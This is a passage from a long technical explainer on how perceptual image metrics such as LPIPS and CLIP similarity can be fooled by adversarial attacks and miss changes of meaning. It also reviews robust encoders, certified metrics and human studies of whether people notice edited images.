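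R-LPIPS also looks much less robust under a better attack. In its developers' test, with a budget of 8/255, its agreement with people fell from 83.0% to 75.2% on one kind of BAPPS triplet, while that of ordinary LPIPS fell from 83.5% to 70.0%. Croce and colleagues tested R-LPIPS at half that budget, and its agreement fell from 72.8% to 7.0% on BAPPS and from 71.6% to 16.2% on NIGHTS. Their attack took 100 steps and altered the reference image, which affects both distances. They also enlarged the BAPPS patches to 224 pixels, which gave the attack more values to change.

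### Proving that a small change cannot flip the choice

A mathematical guarantee does not depend on which attack is used. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to copy DreamSim's embeddings, using only layers that make the network 1-Lipschitz, so the distance between two embeddings is never larger than the L2 distance between the two images. The network also scales every embedding to length 1. The guarantee follows from these two properties.

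1. **A small change to an image can only change its distances a little.** Let f be the network, δ a change to the image x, and y any other image. With one minus the cosine as the distance d,

$$|d(x+\delta,y)-d(x,y)|=|\langle f(x+\delta)-f(x),\,f(y)\rangle|\le\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

The first inequality holds because f(y) has length 1, and the second because f is 1-Lipschitz.

2. **The choice between two candidates cannot flip until the change has used up the closer one's lead.** Let M be the difference between the reference's distances to the two candidates, x₀ and x₁. A change δ to the reference can reduce M by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the distance between the candidates' embeddings. The choice is therefore safe as long as

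$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

If the lead is 0.12 and the candidates' embeddings are 0.4 apart, no change with an L2 norm below 0.3 can flip the choice.

One version of LipSim agreed with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS triplets without an attack. Its guarantee covered 66.4% of triplets for changes with an L2 size of 36/255, and 23.5% for changes of 108/255. L2 size measures the change across the whole image, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 size of 108/255 spread evenly over all the values changes each one by about 0.28 of an intensity step. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1, more than 14 times as large. The guarantee therefore covers much smaller changes than the attacks on vision-language models use.

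LipSim often withstands changes larger than its guarantee covers. With changes of L2 size 2, Ghazanfari and colleagues reduced DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.2% to 0.9%, but LipSim's only from 85.6% to 72.2%. At size 3, their attack reduced LipSim's agreement to 61.8%, while Croce and colleagues measured between 26.5% and 53.1% for three versions of LipSim. Beyond the guaranteed range, the result again depends on the attack.

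### Training CLIP to keep its embeddings in place

The largest improvements came from training CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples. An earlier method, TeCoA, attacks ImageNet photographs during training and teaches the encoder to match each altered photograph with the name of its category. According to *Robust CLIP*, TeCoA has two drawbacks. It trains only with ImageNet's category names, so the encoder may get worse at matching images with other texts. It also compares embeddings by their cosine, which ignores their length, while many vision-language models use embeddings without scaling them to length 1.

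FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), the method that *Robust CLIP* proposes, uses no labels or texts. It solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

where φ is the encoder in training and φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. For each photograph x, the inner part looks for an altered version z whose embedding is as far as possible from the one that the original CLIP gives the unaltered photograph. The outer part adjusts the encoder to bring that embedding back. The unaltered photograph is itself one of the allowed versions, so its embedding has to stay close to the original as well. A vision-language model can therefore switch to the new encoder without further training. FARE needs only about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's original training took.

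Croce and colleagues used these encoders to measure distance and attacked the reference image in each triplet with a budget of 4/255, the same one used to train the robust versions. Each score is the share of triplets on which the distance matches human judgments.

| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| The same with TeCoA | 89.1% | 74.9% | 21.5% |
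| The same with FARE | 87.2% | 65.4% | 14.2% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 26.8% |
| The same with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 19.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A score of 0% means the attack makes the distance choose wrongly every time, which is far worse than guessing. DreamSim scores highest without an attack but close to 0% under one. After further training on NIGHTS, the FARE version of ConvNeXt-B scored 95.3% without an attack, nearly matching DreamSim, and 85.6% under attack.

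Two checks tested whether these results came from a weak attack. For the FARE version of ConvNeXt-B, increasing the attack steps from 100 to 1,000 left the score at 74.3%. A second attack, which used only the metric's scores, found no further failures.

### Why robustness improved agreement with people

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images, and these encoders did worse on captioning and question answering. *Robust CLIP* reports that LLaVA's average score on four sets of these tasks fell from 76.2 with the original encoder to 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. On NIGHTS, however, both methods improved every CLIP encoder that Croce and colleagues tested, by 3.4 to 7.4 percentage points.

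One explanation is that ordinary encoders rely partly on faint patterns that help them match images with captions but mean nothing to people. A small change to an image can reverse these patterns, so adversarial training teaches the encoder to ignore them. The encoder then relies more on features that are harder to disturb and that people also use, such as an object's shape.

An image-reconstruction experiment supports this. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image with slight noise and changed it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise even though the two embeddings were almost identical. With the robust encoders, the photograph's subject, colours and layout were recognisable. The FARE encoder also did best on the odd-one-out comparisons in THINGS, which suggests that its gain on NIGHTS didn't come from discarding category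 information.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody removed only the faint patterns while leaving the rest of the encoder unchanged. The usual loss of accuracy may be absent on NIGHTS because the task is different. Telling two similar dog breeds apart can depend on fine detail that adversarial training suppresses, while choosing the closer of two visibly different pictures depends more on pose, colour and layout.

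### What a robust encoder still gets wrong

On BAPPS, robustness remains low. The FARE version of ViT-L/14 keeps 14.2% under attack, and the best version keeps 30.2%. Both candidates in a BAPPS triplet are damaged copies of the reference, so their distances to it may be close and easy to reorder. A robust CLIP encoder is therefore better for checking large differences between images than faint damage.

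An attacker can also target the robust encoder. An attack with a budget of 4/255 flips about a quarter of the choices that the FARE version of ViT-L/14 would otherwise get right on NIGHTS, and a large enough budget reduces the robust encoders' accuracy to zero. Many recent attacks on vision-language models use 16/255, four times the budget used to train the robust encoders.

Croce and colleagues also tested a filter for pornographic images, which gives each new image the class of the most similar labelled image. At 8/255, they altered pornographic images to resemble safe ones. With ordinary CLIP, the share the filter recognised fell from 91.6% to 4.2%. With the FARE version, it fell only from 92.2% to 75.0%, but a quarter of the altered images still got through.

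*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality and visible change, because any one of them can be attacked and they can disagree about altered images. Two of the nine rate an image without comparing it with its original, and one compares whole collections of images. Different metrics can also make the same mistake. Images that fooled one version of LPIPS also fooled another, so nine good scores are not independent evidence.

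### Scoring the image again

To check a reported distance, an evaluator should first find out which networks the attack used in its objective and its constraint. The evaluator should then score the image with a metric used in neither, preferably one with a different design and different training data.

Croce and colleagues show how much difference this makes. They rebuilt 100 photographs from their embeddings, then used several encoders to measure the cosine similarity between each rebuilt image and its original.

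| Encoder used for scoring | Images rebuilt with ordinary CLIP | Images rebuilt with FARE CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| TeCoA CLIP | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| FARE CLIP | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary DINO | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| FARE DINO | 0.09 | 0.53 |

Ordinary CLIP gives a score of 0.99 to the noise-like images found by searching against it, but both versions of DINO score them below 0.1. Ordinary DINO is easy to attack directly, but it reveals the error here because the search did not use it.

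The TeCoA encoder gives the same noise a cosine similarity of 0.64, which could be mistaken for a fairly good match. A cosine from a new metric therefore needs to be compared with others from the same metric. Testing a claim that the altered dog photograph now resembles the cat photograph would require the cat photograph's similarity to the unaltered dog photograph and to another real cat photograph. If the altered photograph is no closer to the cat photograph than the unaltered one was, the new metric does not support the claim.

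The evaluator should then repeat the measurement after mild random transformations, such as shifts of a few pixels, slight resizing and small changes in brightness. When measuring the distance between two images, the evaluator must apply the same transformation to both, as E-LPIPS does, because shifting only one would raise LPIPS even without an attack. Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 random versions for a precise distance. When measuring the cosine similarity between an image and a text, the evaluator can apply the same transformations to the altered and unaltered images and compare how far each score falls.

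If the score changes sharply under transformations that a viewer would barely notice, it probably depended on a fragile pattern. A stable score is weaker evidence that the metric was not fooled, because attacks such as UnivIntruder and M-Attack already transform the image at random during the search, and their effects are likely to survive a similar test. Random noise with the same pixel budget is a useful control in both checks because it shows how much the score changes without any attempt to fool the metric.

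## Changes of meaning that the distances miss

LPIPS and CLIP distances can also mislead without an attack. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a street to change the speed-limit sign from 30 to 80. A driver would read the two pictures very differently. But the LPIPS distance may be small because almost all of the picture is unchanged, and the CLIP distance may be small because both pictures fit the caption "a street with a speed-limit sign".

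### How averaging hides a small edit

At each layer, LPIPS averages the differences over all positions. In the unweighted squared form, the difference at one position is at most 2 if no activation is negative. If an edit changes the activations at a fraction a of the H × W positions and leaves the others as they were, it adds at most

$$\frac{1}{HW}\,(aHW\times 2)=2a$$

per layer. A digit of 32 by 32 pixels covers 1/64 of an image of 256 by 256, so replacing it with any other pattern adds at most about 0.03 per layer. Over five layers that makes 0.16, or 0.40 in the root form, which is within the limit of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

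The next table applies the same formula to some invented edits.

| Edit | Share of the image | Most it can add per layer |
|---|---|---|
| One digit on a road sign, 20 by 30 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| The letter marking left or right on an X-ray, 60 by 60 pixels in 1,024 by 1,024 | 0.3% | 0.007 |
| A digit of 32 by 32 pixels in 256 by 256 | 1.6% | 0.031 |
| A slight crop or colour shift of the whole picture | 100% | 2 |

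A harmless crop or colour shift will stay far below 2, but it can easily exceed the values in the other rows. If it rotates the activation vector at every position by only about 10 degrees, it adds 0.031. A limit strict enough to exclude the changed digit would then also exclude the crop.

LPIPS reacts to harmless shifts, though less than older metrics do. BAPPS includes a second test, in which viewers say whether a patch and a damaged copy are the same. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) shifted the reference patches by two pixels and assumed that people's answers would stay the same. LPIPS lost about 3 points with its fitted weights and 7 without them, while two traditional metrics lost about 18. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) found that none of the several newer metrics it tested matched the points at which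 people start to notice a rotation, a shift, or a change in size or lighting.

The bound of 2a depends on the share of positions whose activations change, which is larger than the share of edited pixels. In AlexNet, a position in the first compared layer covers 11 by 11 pixels, and one in the fifth covers 163 by 163. A 32-pixel digit in the middle of the picture can affect about 3% of the positions in the first layer but more than half of those in the fifth, where the bound rises above 1. Many of these positions cover mostly background, so their activations probably change little. Still, 0.03 is a reasonable guide only for the early layers, and the total of 0.16 is not guaranteed. In the weighted form, each layer's bound also has to be multiplied by the square of that layer's largest channel weight.

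An evaluator can average over a smaller area by computing LPIPS on a crop around the edit. In a crop of 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the patches that Zhang and colleagues used, the same digit covers a quarter of the area, and the most it can add per layer rises from 0.03 to 0.5. But a high distance on the crop only shows that something visible changed there, since a splash of mud on the sign could score as high as a new digit.

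### Pairs that CLIP can hardly tell apart

CLIP's image encoder compresses a whole picture into one embedding. Its training rewards encoding details that help match the picture with its caption. Few captions mention which way a dog is facing, so there is little reward for encoding that detail.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced the term "CLIP-blind pairs" for images that look clearly different but have very similar CLIP embeddings. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained only on images. They then inspected the pairs and wrote a simple question about each difference, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. Their benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

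Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. A vision-language model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4V scored 38.7% and LLaVA-1.5 24.7%. Scoring the volunteers on single questions rather than pairs exaggerates the gap somewhat. If their errors were independent, they would have got about 92% of pairs right.

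The researchers also tested CLIP models directly, by having them match two images with two short descriptions. This version of the test has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference. The table shows four of the nine kinds and the average over all nine. SigLIP, DFN and EVA02 are later models of the same general type as CLIP.

| Encoder | Parameters | Orientation | Count | Position | Colour | Average of all nine |
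|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.4 billion | 13.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| SigLIP, ViT-SO | 0.9 billion | 26.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 37.8% |
| DFN, ViT-H | 1.0 billion | 20.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| EVA02, ViT-bigE | 5.0 billion | 13.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

OpenAI's model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. If two images have almost the same embedding, they tend to match the same description, and then the model gets the pair wrong. The score is also low partly because the researchers looked for pairs of images that this encoder places close together. It therefore doesn't show how often CLIP would fail on ordinary pictures, and the comparison favours the other encoders. The scores for single categories are also rough, because one pair changes each score by 6.67 points (*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*,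 2026).

Some of the vision-language models' errors seem to come from the encoder. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the CLIP features in an early version of LLaVA with DINOv2 features, its MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but it became worse at following instructions. Giving the model both sets of features side by side raised the score from 5.5% to 16.7% without that loss.

The 2024 scores of vision-language models are now mostly out of date. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks that are hard for models, GPT-5 scored 42%, 71% and 65% on three groups of tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 56%, 85% and 84%. However, *AppCon-Bench* (2026) reports that people still match the appearance of materials better than every model tested, including Qwen3-VL, whose encoder comes from the newer SigLIP 2 family. Neither benchmark separates the encoder's errors from those of the language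 model.

Encoders have improved less clearly. *un²CLIP* (2025) improves CLIP's scores on these pairs by training it further with an image generator, and *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) does so by aligning CLIP's embeddings with those of DINOv2. But many attack papers still measure similarity with OpenAI's original CLIP models, where a cosine similarity of 0.95 between an image and its altered version is weak evidence that the content is the same. A low DINOv2 similarity is a reason to look for a difference, although the difference may not matter.

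### Who does what to whom

Comparisons between an image and a text can also miss changes of meaning that come from word order. The captions "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced the ARO benchmark (Attribution, Relation and Order), which tests whether a model can pick the right caption for an image over rearranged versions of it. Several models scored at or below chance.

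*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) gives results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on several such tests. The model scored 58.9% on ARO and 75.6% on SugarCrepe, a later benchmark whose wrong captions sound more natural. Guessing between two captions would score 50%. On Winoground, where each example has two images and two captions made of the same words, the model made every match correctly in only 8.8% of cases, about half the rate expected from guessing.

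CLIP is just as weak at spatial relations. *ReCLIP* (2022) tested it with generated pictures of simple objects and phrases that placed one object to the left or right of another, in front of it or behind it. The relation in the phrase had little effect on CLIP's scores.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training cannot solve the problem. They claim to prove that if a single embedding space represents basic image content correctly under cosine similarity, it cannot also represent which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation. Their argument starts with an image of two objects. Its embedding should be close to the embedding of each object and far from those of all other objects. The position that best meets both demands is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length 1. If colours add up in the same way, a red cube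 with a blue sphere gives

$$\text{red}+\text{cube}+\text{blue}+\text{sphere}$$

and a blue cube with a red sphere gives the same sum, so the two images have the same embedding.

The proof is weakest where it moves from "close to the right objects" to "exactly at the best position". To recognise the objects, an encoder only has to place the image closer to the right ones than to the wrong ones. It could still do this if it moved the embedding slightly away from the sum, in one direction for the first pairing and in another for the second. The proof therefore seems to cover only an encoder that represents objects as well as possible, not every encoder that recognises them.

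*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) presents evidence that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings each encode which attribute belongs to which object, but that comparing an image with a text loses this information. An image-to-image cosine may therefore register a swap of colours that an image-to-text cosine misses.

### What is not in the picture

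CLIP is a poor tool for checking whether an altered photograph still shows a dog by comparing the photograph with the texts "a dog" and "no dog". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) found that models like CLIP often give the two phrases almost the same embedding.

The NegBench benchmark has about 79,000 examples. In one task, a model must choose the right description of an image from four options that differ in what they affirm or deny. Most CLIP models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. On one set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP scored 82% when the right answer named something in the picture, but 3% when the right answer said that something was absent.

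A score of 3% is much worse than guessing because the questions lead a model that ignores the word "not" to the wrong answer. For a photograph of a dog, the right answer might be "This image does not include a cat" and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". Such a model will choose the sentence about the dog.

Larger encoders did no better, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, a more recent model. Two CLIP-style models built for medical images scored 15.8 and 33.2 percentage points lower when the questions about chest X-rays included negation. Further training helps somewhat. The method from *HANCLIP* (2026) raised the combined retrieval score of CLIP ViT-B/32 on negated captions from 326 to 362. These results are for models that compare embeddings. A vision-language model that answers in words may handle "not" better, because its language model processes the question.

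To check for the dog, it is safer to use only the text "a dog" and compare the altered photograph's cosine with the original's.

### Written words that outweigh the object

CLIP can also make the opposite error and register a large change of content where people see hardly any. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. This probably happens because captions in the training data often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name of a product.

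CLIP can still miss differences in text. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was right on only one of the 15 pairs that differed in text or symbols. Apparently, a single word can pull the embedding strongly towards an object, but a small difference between two signs hardly changes it.

If an altered photograph has a higher CLIP similarity to the text "a cat" than the original does, an evaluator should check whether the word "cat" appears in it. If it does, the evaluator can cover that area in both photographs and score them again to see how much of the rise came from the writing.

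### Digits that people relabel and classifiers do not

The clearest experiments on missed changes of meaning use handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered digits as little as possible until people read them differently, then checked whether classifiers' labels changed too. The same five researchers extended the work the next year (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020).

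One method tries to change as few pixels as possible. To turn an 8 into another digit, it works as follows:

1. Take the training images of all other digits, and rotate, shift, skew and resize them slightly.
2. Choose the result that is closest to the 8, for example a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ by more than half of the intensity range, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of these clusters into the 8, and keep the version that a generative model rates as a plausible digit.

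The successful images differed from their originals in 26 of 784 pixels on average. A second method blended a digit with one from another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 of the intensity range. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave the same label and that label differed from the original. This rule excludes scribbles that people can no longer read as any particular digit. It also doesn't use a classifier, so it measures only whether the meaning changed for people.

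The table shows how often the alterations succeeded. The last two columns show how often a classifier gave a successfully altered image the new label that people gave it. Binary-ABS is a classifier designed to resist small changes.

| Limit on the change | Success, automatic | Success, by hand | Ordinary classifier agrees | Binary-ABS agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (L0) | 55% | not reported | 80% | 47% |
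| 0.3 per pixel (L∞) | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 per pixel (L∞) | 37% | 88% | 51% | 8% |

The ordinary classifier agreed with people more often than Binary-ABS did in every row, and more often than any of the other robust classifiers tested. The percentages are uncertain because each automatic method altered only 100 digits. At a limit of 0.3, about 21 of them count as successes, so one image changes the agreement by about five percentage points.

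Even a classifier with a mathematical guarantee often disagreed with people about the altered digits. A proof guarantees that it labels at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but the proof assumes that such changes do not alter the correct label. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

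Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off in their own classifier. Ordinary adversarial training raised its accuracy on adversarial examples from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its agreement with people on the hand-edited digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of altered image gave 79.0% accuracy and 71.0% agreement. This depended on people labelling the new training images, because the algorithm's own labels were often wrong.

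### Why a badly chosen distance forces these errors

Tramèr and colleagues give a general argument. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people label it differently. Suppose a classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of x.

- If ε is larger than ε*, the region includes an image that people label differently, so the classifier is wrong about that image.
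- If ε is smaller than ε*, that image may lie outside the region. But so do all harmless changes larger than ε, and the classifier may still get those wrong.

No choice of ε avoids both errors if some harmless changes are larger than ε*. Pixel norms have this problem, since shifting a digit by one pixel can change more pixels than turning it into another digit.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. It resists most small changes because this step removes them. But the step can also make two greyscale images identical even though people read one as a 1 and the other as a 4.

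High accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't rule out such errors. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so few of them are near the border between two digits. A classifier can then score well using features that work only on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example, since it predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

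### From pixel norms to LPIPS and CLIP

The argument applies to any distance that gives some harmless change a higher score than a change of meaning. LPIPS does so if a slight crop of the street photograph scores higher than the edit from 30 to 80. How much this matters depends on the limit and the task. If we ignore the way deep layers spread an edit, a root-form limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to replace any region of up to 40 by 40 pixels in a 256 by 256 image. A classifier that gave every image within that limit the same label could not read small road signs reliably. It would have less trouble telling dogs from cats, because the animal usually fills much more of the picture.

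The digit experiments did not test LPIPS, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not look for changes within their LPIPS limit that would make people label an image differently. Viewers noticed only about a quarter of the LPA changes at a limit of 0.5, so those images probably kept their meaning. But LPA searches for images that mislead a classifier, and a search for images that people would relabel might find very different ones within the same limit.

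A filter that treats two images as the same whenever their CLIP cosine similarity is above 0.95 will confuse pictures that people can easily tell apart, such as the CLIP-blind pairs. Lowering the threshold so that the apple with the label still counts as an apple would make the filter confuse even more of them.

Robust CLIP encoders differ because their training limits pixel changes rather than CLIP distances. Few photographs change meaning within FARE's budget of 4/255, but the risk grows with the budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of 16/255 that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

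Robust training may even reduce the problem for embeddings. Tramèr and colleagues mention evidence that in robust classifiers it is harder to find two images that people label differently but that have almost the same internal representations. This would fit the finding that the robust CLIP encoders agree better with people on NIGHTS. A model's labels can thus become too invariant while its embeddings become better at separating different images, so an evaluator has to test labels and embeddings separately.

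## Checking what people see

A researcher can find out whether people still see a dog in an altered picture by asking them what it shows. Laidlaw and colleagues instead asked viewers whether two pictures were the same or different, but a viewer can answer "different" and still see a dog in both. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers on unrestricted attacks and finds that many ignore image quality or measure it only with automated scores, without asking viewers.

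Human checks matter most for unrestricted attacks. These attacks don't limit how much the pixels can change, so the altered image may no longer match its original label. Sometimes the only evidence that it still does is a high CLIP similarity or a low LPIPS distance.

### Recolouring a picture, or redrawing it

Natural Color Fool (NCF) changes only the colours of a photograph, leaving outlines and layout the same. It divides the photograph into segments, such as a wall, the sky or an animal, and gives them new colours taken from a large collection of real scenes. It then searches for the colours that best mislead the classifier.

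DiffAttack and ACA use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Both attacks convert the photograph into a latent, a compressed code that the generator can turn back into pixels. They adjust this code until the decoded picture misleads the classifier.

The two attacks try to preserve the content in different ways. DiffAttack keeps the generator's self-attention maps close to those of the original. These maps record which parts of the picture the generator connects, so keeping them stable should preserve the layout. ACA restricts the code to a region that should decode into natural-looking pictures, and limits how far the code may move. Neither attack limits pixel changes, and a small change in the code can alter the whole picture.

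Fazlija and colleagues describe the typical results of three attacks. NCF often adds strong colours across the entire image. DiffAttack mainly alters edges in the background, often leaves textures unrealistically smooth and can garble text. ACA produces effectively new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and show the main object in a rather abstract form.

### The highest CLIP score and the fewest "same item" votes

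Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, give up the original photograph altogether. Their attack starts from an object, such as one particular corgi, and generates a new picture of it that a classifier mislabels. They first train a diffusion model on 30 pictures of the object in different poses and places. The attack then draws pictures x with probability

$$p(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{object}}(x)\cdot e^{-c\,f(x,t)}$$

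where p_object is high for pictures that the diffusion model considers likely for this object, f is low when the classifier is confident in the target label t, and c sets the balance between the two. ProbAttack, an earlier method, is the same attack with a model trained on a single photograph.

For every object and target label, the researchers draw ten pictures and keep the one for which the classifier ranks the target label highest. When several pictures tie, as they often do, the conservative version keeps the one in which the classifier is least confident of the target, and the aggressive version keeps the one in which it is most confident.

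With 26 objects and 30 target labels, each method produced 780 pictures. The table gives their average CLIP similarity to the originals, the score from a user study, and how often the attacked classifier, a ResNet-50, gave the target label.

| Method | CLIP similarity | "Same item" score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 0.873 | 0.186 | 1.2% |
| ProbAttack | 0.858 | 0.804 | 59.2% |
| Concept-based, conservative | 0.828 | 0.965 | 97.8% |
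| DiffAttack | 0.809 | 0.758 | 84.2% |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 0.804 | 0.881 | 97.8% |
| ACA | 0.786 | 0.281 | 6.0% |

NCF has the highest CLIP similarity but the lowest score from people. An evaluator using only CLIP similarity would have picked NCF as the method that best preserves content. The researchers repeated the CLIP measurement with four other attacked classifiers, and NCF came first every time.

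The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.14, where 1 would mean that CLIP scores and human judgments put the methods in the same order and −1 that they put them in reverse order. The table shows that a method can score well on CLIP and badly with people, but it doesn't show that CLIP similarity is unrelated to human judgment. Leaving out NCF raises the correlation to 0.50, and with only six methods, chance remains a plausible explanation unless the correlation is beyond about 0.89 in either direction. Two of the six are also the same attack with different selection rules. Because the table has only averages, it can't show whether CLIP similarity matches people's judgments of individual pictures.

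In the user study, five annotators saw pairs of images and judged whether both showed the "same item". They were instructed to answer "no" if the object was badly distorted or if a clear difference in colour affected recognition, but to ignore extra or missing accessories.

This question is stricter than asking annotators to name the object, which nobody did. The colour rule counts directly against NCF, which changes only colours. If NCF turns a white sneaker bright red, an annotator may reasonably decide that it is a different item, though everyone would still call it a sneaker. NCF's score of 0.186 therefore doesn't mean that people saw different kinds of object in four out of five pictures. Colour is a less likely explanation for ACA's low score, because ACA also redraws shapes.

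The CLIP column has a different problem. NCF doesn't change the outlines, pose or background, and CLIP's embedding apparently depends more on these than on the colours. The concept-based attack changes pose and background on purpose, which lowers the similarity even if the corgi is still recognisable. The dataset has five or six real photographs of each object, so Zhang and colleagues could have made a useful comparison by computing the CLIP similarity between two real photographs of the same corgi, and between photographs of two different corgis. If two real photographs of the same object typically have a similarity of 0.83, 0.828 is as good as anyone could expect.

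The last column shows that NCF made the classifier give the target label for only 9 of its 780 pictures, so nearly all of the votes on NCF concern failed attacks. Evidence that a picture fools a model and still shows people the same thing must come from pictures that do both, so a study should report the votes on successful attacks separately.

### How many edits people catch

SCOOTER is a standard procedure for testing whether people can tell that an image has been edited. Fazlija and colleagues used it on six unrestricted attacks with 346 online participants. Each participant judged one attack, in four steps:

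1. A test for colour blindness, with five images. One wrong answer excluded the participant.
2. A short explanation of common edits, followed by six pairs of images. Participants had to find the edited image in at least five pairs.
3. The main task, with 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones in random order. Participants saw one image at a time and rated it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").
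4. Six attention checks mixed in with the main task. Three were obviously damaged images, and three were images with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Failing two of the six excluded the participant.

Of the 128 people invited for the first attack, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test and 5 failed the attention checks. Others dropped out or had technical problems, and 74 remained. All of them had declared that they weren't colour-blind. Some people probably failed the colour test through carelessness, because many overlooked the option "I don't see a digit".

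The study covered three attacks besides NCF, DiffAttack and ACA. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and AdvPP is the method that Zhang and colleagues call ProbAttack. The last column gives ratings by GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Attack | Participants | Altered images | Unaltered images | Gap | GPT-4o, altered images |
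|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 74 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| NCF | 61 | −1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | −1.5 |
| AdvPP | 50 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| ACA | 50 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | −0.6 |

Participants detected all six attacks. Even for AdvPP, the hardest to spot, altered images scored on average 1.1 points below unaltered ones on a scale spanning 4 points. AdvPP also made participants less sure about the unaltered images, which scored 0.6 instead of the usual 0.9 or 1.0. Participants also took longer, almost 24 minutes instead of the usual 18 or 19.

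Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that attacked and unaltered images differ noticeably. This assumption is rejected only if the ratings are close enough. They counted a gap of up to 0.2 points as close enough, based on simulations in which they repeatedly picked 50 participants at random and the average rating of unaltered photographs varied by nearly that much. An ordinary significance test could not have shown that an attack is invisible, because a small or careless study may fail to find a difference that exists.

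None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test, which checked whether the gap was below 0.2. A very small study would also fail this test, so failing it doesn't prove a difference. But the p-value was 1.000 for every attack, so the reverse test, for a gap above 0.2, would have been significant by a wide margin.

The study's design made the edits easier to catch. Participants knew that some images were edited, had practised on examples and could compete for a place on a leaderboard. The study excluded anyone who couldn't find edits in the practice pairs, so the results describe alert and fairly skilled viewers. The attacked classifier had also been trained to resist small changes, so the attacks may have needed larger ones. The researchers suggest this is one reason NCF's colours look more extreme in their study than in the original paper.

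Participants gave 17,300 ratings to 6,924 altered images, an average of 2.5 per image. That total is plenty for comparing attacks, but each image has far too few ratings to be judged on its own.

### Looking real and showing the same thing

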